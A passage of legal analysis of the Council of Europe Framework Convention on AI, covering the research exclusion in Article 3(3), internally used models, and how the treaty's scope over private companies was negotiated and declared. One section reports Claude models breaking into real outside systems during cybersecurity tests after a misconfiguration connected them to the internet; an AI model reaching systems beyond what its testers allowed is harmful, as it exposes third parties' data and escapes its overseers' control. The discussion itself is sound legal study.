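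Under paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report, systems that researchers make available for use must in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". The exclusion therefore works more like a postponement. A developer that expects to sell its system has good reason to record where its training data came from, because the government's measures may later require this information. This reading also fits Article 16, under which governments must, where appropriate, require testing before a system's first use. That duty would achieve little if everything before release stayed outside the Convention permanently.

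Article 3(3) also leaves two provisions intact. Under Article 13, governments are "called upon" to enable controlled test environments, where appropriate. This wording is weaker than the duty in the January 2023 draft, and developers do not have to use such environments. Article 25(2) requires Parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, on AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks arising in research. But the Convention does not expressly require developers to report those risks, so a government may have little information about them to share.

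### Models that stay inside the company

Some developers use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. No court or Council of Europe body has decided whether such a model has been "made available for use", so any answer has to be based on the Convention's wording.

A model that hundreds of employees use every day to write software or choose job applicants is available for use in the ordinary sense, and Article 3(3) does not mention the public, customers or a market. A developer could object that the Explanatory Report mentions "supply" and "making the systems available for use" as a single stage, which suggests handing the system to someone else. The EU's AI Act is clearer, because its research exclusion ends when a developer puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supply "for own use".

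The better reading is that routine internal work with a model counts as use, while experiments to find out what the model can do remain research. On this reading, when a company uses one model to build the next, the older model is in use, but the work on its unreleased successor is still research and development.

Even on this reading, the Convention would apply to the model only if its use could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The use of a model that screens job applicants plainly could, but the use of one that only corrects code might not, unless the model had access to personal data or could act outside the company's network.

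### Tests that reach real systems

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had instructions describing a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

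The Convention did not yet bind anyone, and there is no ruling on how Article 3(3) would apply to such an incident, so the question is a matter of interpretation. If the model was already on sale, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the system was available for use. For an unreleased model, the outcome would depend on the phrase "undertaken in such a way". The developer could argue that it had set up a closed test, and that an accident during the test was not part of how the test was undertaken.

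This argument is weak because Article 3(3) refers to the test's potential to affect human rights, not to the developer's intention. A model that can break into other people's computers and has a live connection to them could expose private data, so the exclusion would probably not apply, even if nobody had noticed the connection. The result could be different if the model could reach only systems that held no personal data and provided no important service, since not every break-in affects human rights.

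On this reading, a developer cannot know that its test falls outside the Convention until it has checked what the model can reach. For models with strong hacking abilities, that check is already much of the risk assessment that the exclusion was supposed to spare researchers.

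## Private companies: what each government may choose

The first draft of the Convention, dated June 2022, covered both companies and public authorities. Article 4 applied to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Public authorities had some extra duties, such as finding a legal basis for each system and considering beforehand whether they needed it. But for any system that posed significant risks, Article 12 required governments to make developers and users reduce those risks and keep records of how they did so. This requirement could have covered both the company that sells the face-recognition system and the shop that uses it to spot known shoplifters. Under the final treaty, each government decides how to deal with the shop.

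### Three options in December 2023

The chair kept the equal treatment in January 2023, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. The July 2023 draft no longer mentioned public or private actors, but it applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so companies were still covered. The disagreement became visible in the Council of Europe's draft of December 2023, which contained three options:

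- Option A applied the Convention to everyone, with no distinction between public and private.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, each Party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C had the same general scope as option A, but governments would only have to address the risks from private entities "progressively".

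Under option C, the treaty would have covered the shop from the start, but the shop's government could have taken years to act. The final clause treats the public and private sectors separately, as option B did, and takes the duty to "address risks and impacts" from option C. The negotiators dropped "progressively", which makes the duty immediate. They also lowered the standard from steps "in accordance with the requirements of this Convention" to steps in line with the treaty's object and purpose.

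### Who wanted companies left out

Because the drafting group met in private, most of what is known about governments' positions comes from leaks and later interviews. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023) quoted an American proposal from a meeting in Strasbourg around the start of June 2023. Under the proposal, the Convention would have covered only AI systems used or developed by a government or on its behalf. Each government could then have declared "the extent to which this Convention shall apply" to anyone else.

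Accounts agree that Canada and the United Kingdom supported Washington, but differ on Israel and Japan. Euractiv also named Israel, while Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews with people involved, also named Japan. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) named all four countries, and reported that they and the United States had threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the United Kingdom did not join other delegations in asking for private-sector coverage in the written comments of 2022, which fits its reported support for Washington. The United Kingdom was the only one of these allies with a vote in the CAI.

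The American argument was mainly about domestic law. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators therefore insisted that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including uses by companies working for public agencies, because existing law already let the government regulate those uses.

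Industry also applied pressure. The *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (January 2024) from SIIA, an American software industry association, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to reject binding standards for private industry. It warned against handing regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". This described the treaty poorly, since it would bind the United States only if the country ratified it. Companies that took part in the negotiations, such as Meta and Microsoft, were less vocal. Hoxtell found that the American ones expected no new rules from the treaty, while those based in the EU would be subject to the AI Act anyway.

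The European Commission wanted the opposite default, with companies covered unless a government excluded them. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, the Commission offered this right to exclude companies as a concession to the United States. The EU's data protection supervisor went further, warning in a statement of 11 March 2024 that limiting the treaty to public authorities would "contradict the overall policy objective" (quoted in Ævarsdóttir's report to the Parliamentary Assembly).

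Civil society observers wanted the convention to cover companies and public authorities equally. Global Partners Digital (2024), a human rights organisation with observer status, argued for this throughout the negotiations. The joint statement of July 2023, which also appeared in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), called for a broad scope. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, sponsored an open letter in January 2024 that hundreds of AI experts signed.

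The observers had to make these arguments without attending the drafting sessions. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the sessions to be closed so that countries' positions would not become public. According to an earlier Euractiv article that Statewatch quotes, the committee never formally decided this, but the secretariat wrote the American proposal into the minutes as if it had. Officials told Hoxtell that closed sessions were faster and allowed franker discussion, since positions had been leaking.

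Another letter to Blinken, also quoted by Ævarsdóttir, contained the best answer to the American legal argument. If American law was the difficulty, the United States could seek an exception for itself and need not "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". That would have solved the legal problem but not the political one, because the American government would have had to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty, whereas its own proposal would have let it leave them out without declaring anything.

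Shortly before the last meeting, negotiators were considering several clauses that would have let a government exclude companies. One of them imposed strict conditions and still required the government to address the risks. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted it, since full coverage would have remained the rule. The drafting group instead chose what she describes as a system "à la carte".

### What the compromise requires

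According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, Article 3(1)(a) covers private actors such as companies under contract with a public authority and private providers of public services. If the police direct a shop to search its camera images for a wanted man, the shop is acting for them, and the Convention applies in full to that search. When the police buy finished software, it is less clear whether the Convention also applies in full to the software's development. Public procurement is covered, so the police should ask for evidence of testing before they buy. But the company developed the product for itself, so the development probably falls under the choice left to each government.

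When the shop looks for shoplifters for its own purposes, Article 3(1)(b) requires the government to address the risks. Under the Explanatory Report, the government must adopt or maintain measures, not just acknowledge the risks. These measures can be "administrative and voluntary", so the government can meet its duty without placing a legal obligation on the shop.

When it signs or ratifies, each government declares whether it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration at any time. The drafters expected governments that choose other measures to do more as their regulation develops. However, nothing in the clause prevents a government that has promised to apply the chapters from switching to other measures later, as long as it still meets its existing human rights obligations.

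Article 3(1)(b) requires every Party to address the risks from private companies' AI activities and to choose whether to apply Chapters II to VI to those companies. No Party can decline the duty, and the text sets no default for the choice. Hoxtell therefore goes too far in writing that the "opt-in approach prevailed" and in describing the private sector, in places, as excluded from the treaty. Under a true opt-in, such as the American proposal of 2023, a government that did nothing would have no obligations regarding companies. "Opt-out" is also inaccurate, because Chapters II to VI would then apply to companies until a government excluded them.

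### One shop, three governments

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, contained only three declarations on private actors. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI. The EU also chose Chapters II to VI, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The other 18 signatories had made no such declaration and may wait until they ratify to make one. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified five days after the date of the record.

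Suppose the Convention is in force and the shop's software wrongly matches a customer with a known shoplifter. A guard stops her at the door and tells her never to come back.

If the shop is in Norway, the government must have measures that apply the Convention's duties on documentation, complaints and risk assessment to private companies. The customer should be able to find out enough to contest the match if the system significantly affects her human rights. She can't sue the shop under the Convention, so her options depend on Norwegian law, including the EU's data protection rules, which Norway applies as a member of the European Economic Area.

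In Ukraine, the government must still address the risk of false matches, but it does not have to follow Articles 14 to 16. It might issue guidance to retailers or encourage them to adopt a code of conduct. If the shop ignored the code, the customer could not complain that Ukraine had failed to give her the information described in Article 14. Her strongest international argument would come from the ECHR, which requires Ukraine to protect people's private lives against companies as well as officials. Ukraine's declaration does not specify which measures the government plans to take. Ukraine's legal obligations may change if it joins the EU, since it would then have to apply the AI Act.

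If the shop is in a country that has ratified without declaring anything, its government has breached the duty to declare but must still address the risks. The customer might argue that, given the treaty's purpose, a government that makes no declaration accepts full coverage. This argument is weak because the negotiators considered making full coverage the default and then chose a clause with no default. She is probably in much the same position as the customer in Ukraine, except that nobody knows which course her government has taken. Outside Europe, she could not rely on the ECHR either.

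### The EU's promise and the AI Act

The EU's declaration is similar to Norway's but narrower. In it, the EU promises to use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Other EU laws "may also apply". The Council of the European Union's decision approving ratification is stricter, providing that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In practice, what the Convention requires of a French or German shop therefore depends on those laws.

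The AI Act classes face recognition systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, so their developers must manage risks, test the systems and document how they work. Before a shop acts on a match, at least two people must separately confirm it, which is more specific than anything in the Convention. *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (Cepeda and Cunha, 2026), the European Parliament's report on ratification, calls the Convention an international baseline and argues more generally that EU law already protects people better.

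This is true for many high-risk systems, but not in every case. Cepeda and Cunha present the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights as an important bridge to the Convention, but it applies to certain uses by public authorities and providers of public services. An ordinary shop does not have to carry one out, though data protection law may require it to assess the effects on privacy. The AI Act also imposes few duties on systems outside its high-risk categories, whereas Article 16 of the Convention is not limited to a list of categories. And if a French company sells its face-recognition software only to shops outside the EU, the AI Act generally does not apply to the product, and the EU's declaration does not commit the EU to covering it.

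The timing also depends on the AI Act. Some of its bans have applied since February 2025, including one on AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as face recognition. Such a delay would leave shops without the main rules through which the EU has promised to apply the Convention to them, although the declaration would not change.

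The better reading of the declaration is that the EU has promised to meet its obligations in full and has named the AI Act as the law it means to use. If the AI Act leaves a gap that no other EU law fills, the EU is still responsible for it. The declaration could also be read as limiting the EU's obligations to whatever the AI Act covers at a given time, but it would then amount to a reservation, and the Convention prohibits almost all reservations.

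### What the concession bought

The negotiators gave governments this choice mainly to bring in more countries. According to Hoxtell, several EU governments, including France and Germany, valued wide participation above an ambitious text. They risked little by this, because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. People in countries with no such law are less protected as a result.

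The concession produced signatures from the five states that had reportedly threatened to stay away. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan in February 2025. But none of them had ratified by late November 2026, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. So far, the negotiators have weakened the treaty to accommodate states that are not bound by it. The choice is also open to every other government, and Ukraine, which none of these accounts lists among Washington's supporters, has already used it.

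In its opinion of April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and objected that nobody could predict what the treaty would require. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* reports that the Assembly adopted the opinion by 66 votes to none. The Assembly proposed an amendment on national security and defence but not on companies, because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the deal. It urged all member states to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. Only two had declared a choice by late October 2026, and they chose differently.

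The difference between Norway and Ukraine can fairly be called a loophole, but the minimum duty still has some value. Under the American proposal of 2023, a government could have ignored private companies altogether. Now it must do something about them and report on it to the Conference of the Parties. Ævarsdóttir regards this reporting duty, which was part of the same deal, as compensation for the unequal scope, and the Assembly hopes that peer pressure will make up for the rest. Nobody can test that yet, because even if the Convention entered into force in April 2027, the first reports would not be due until 2029. The Conference could respond to a poor report only with recommendations.

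### Companies that work for the security services

The exclusions in the rest of Article 3 also apply to companies, so they limit the effect of a government's declaration. Norway made its declaration under Article 3(1)(b) alone, so it can still use the national security exclusion to leave out a company's work for its intelligence service. It can do this even when the company is acting for a public authority, because the exclusion overrides Article 3(1)(a) too.

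Likewise, if the intelligence service asks the shop's owner to check the faces on camera against a suspected spy's photograph, Norway may treat that search as a national security activity and not apply the Convention to it. The Convention still covers the search for shoplifters, even though the same software is running both searches on the same customers at once. A customer whom the guard stops by mistake would need to know which search produced the match, and the shop may not be free to tell her.
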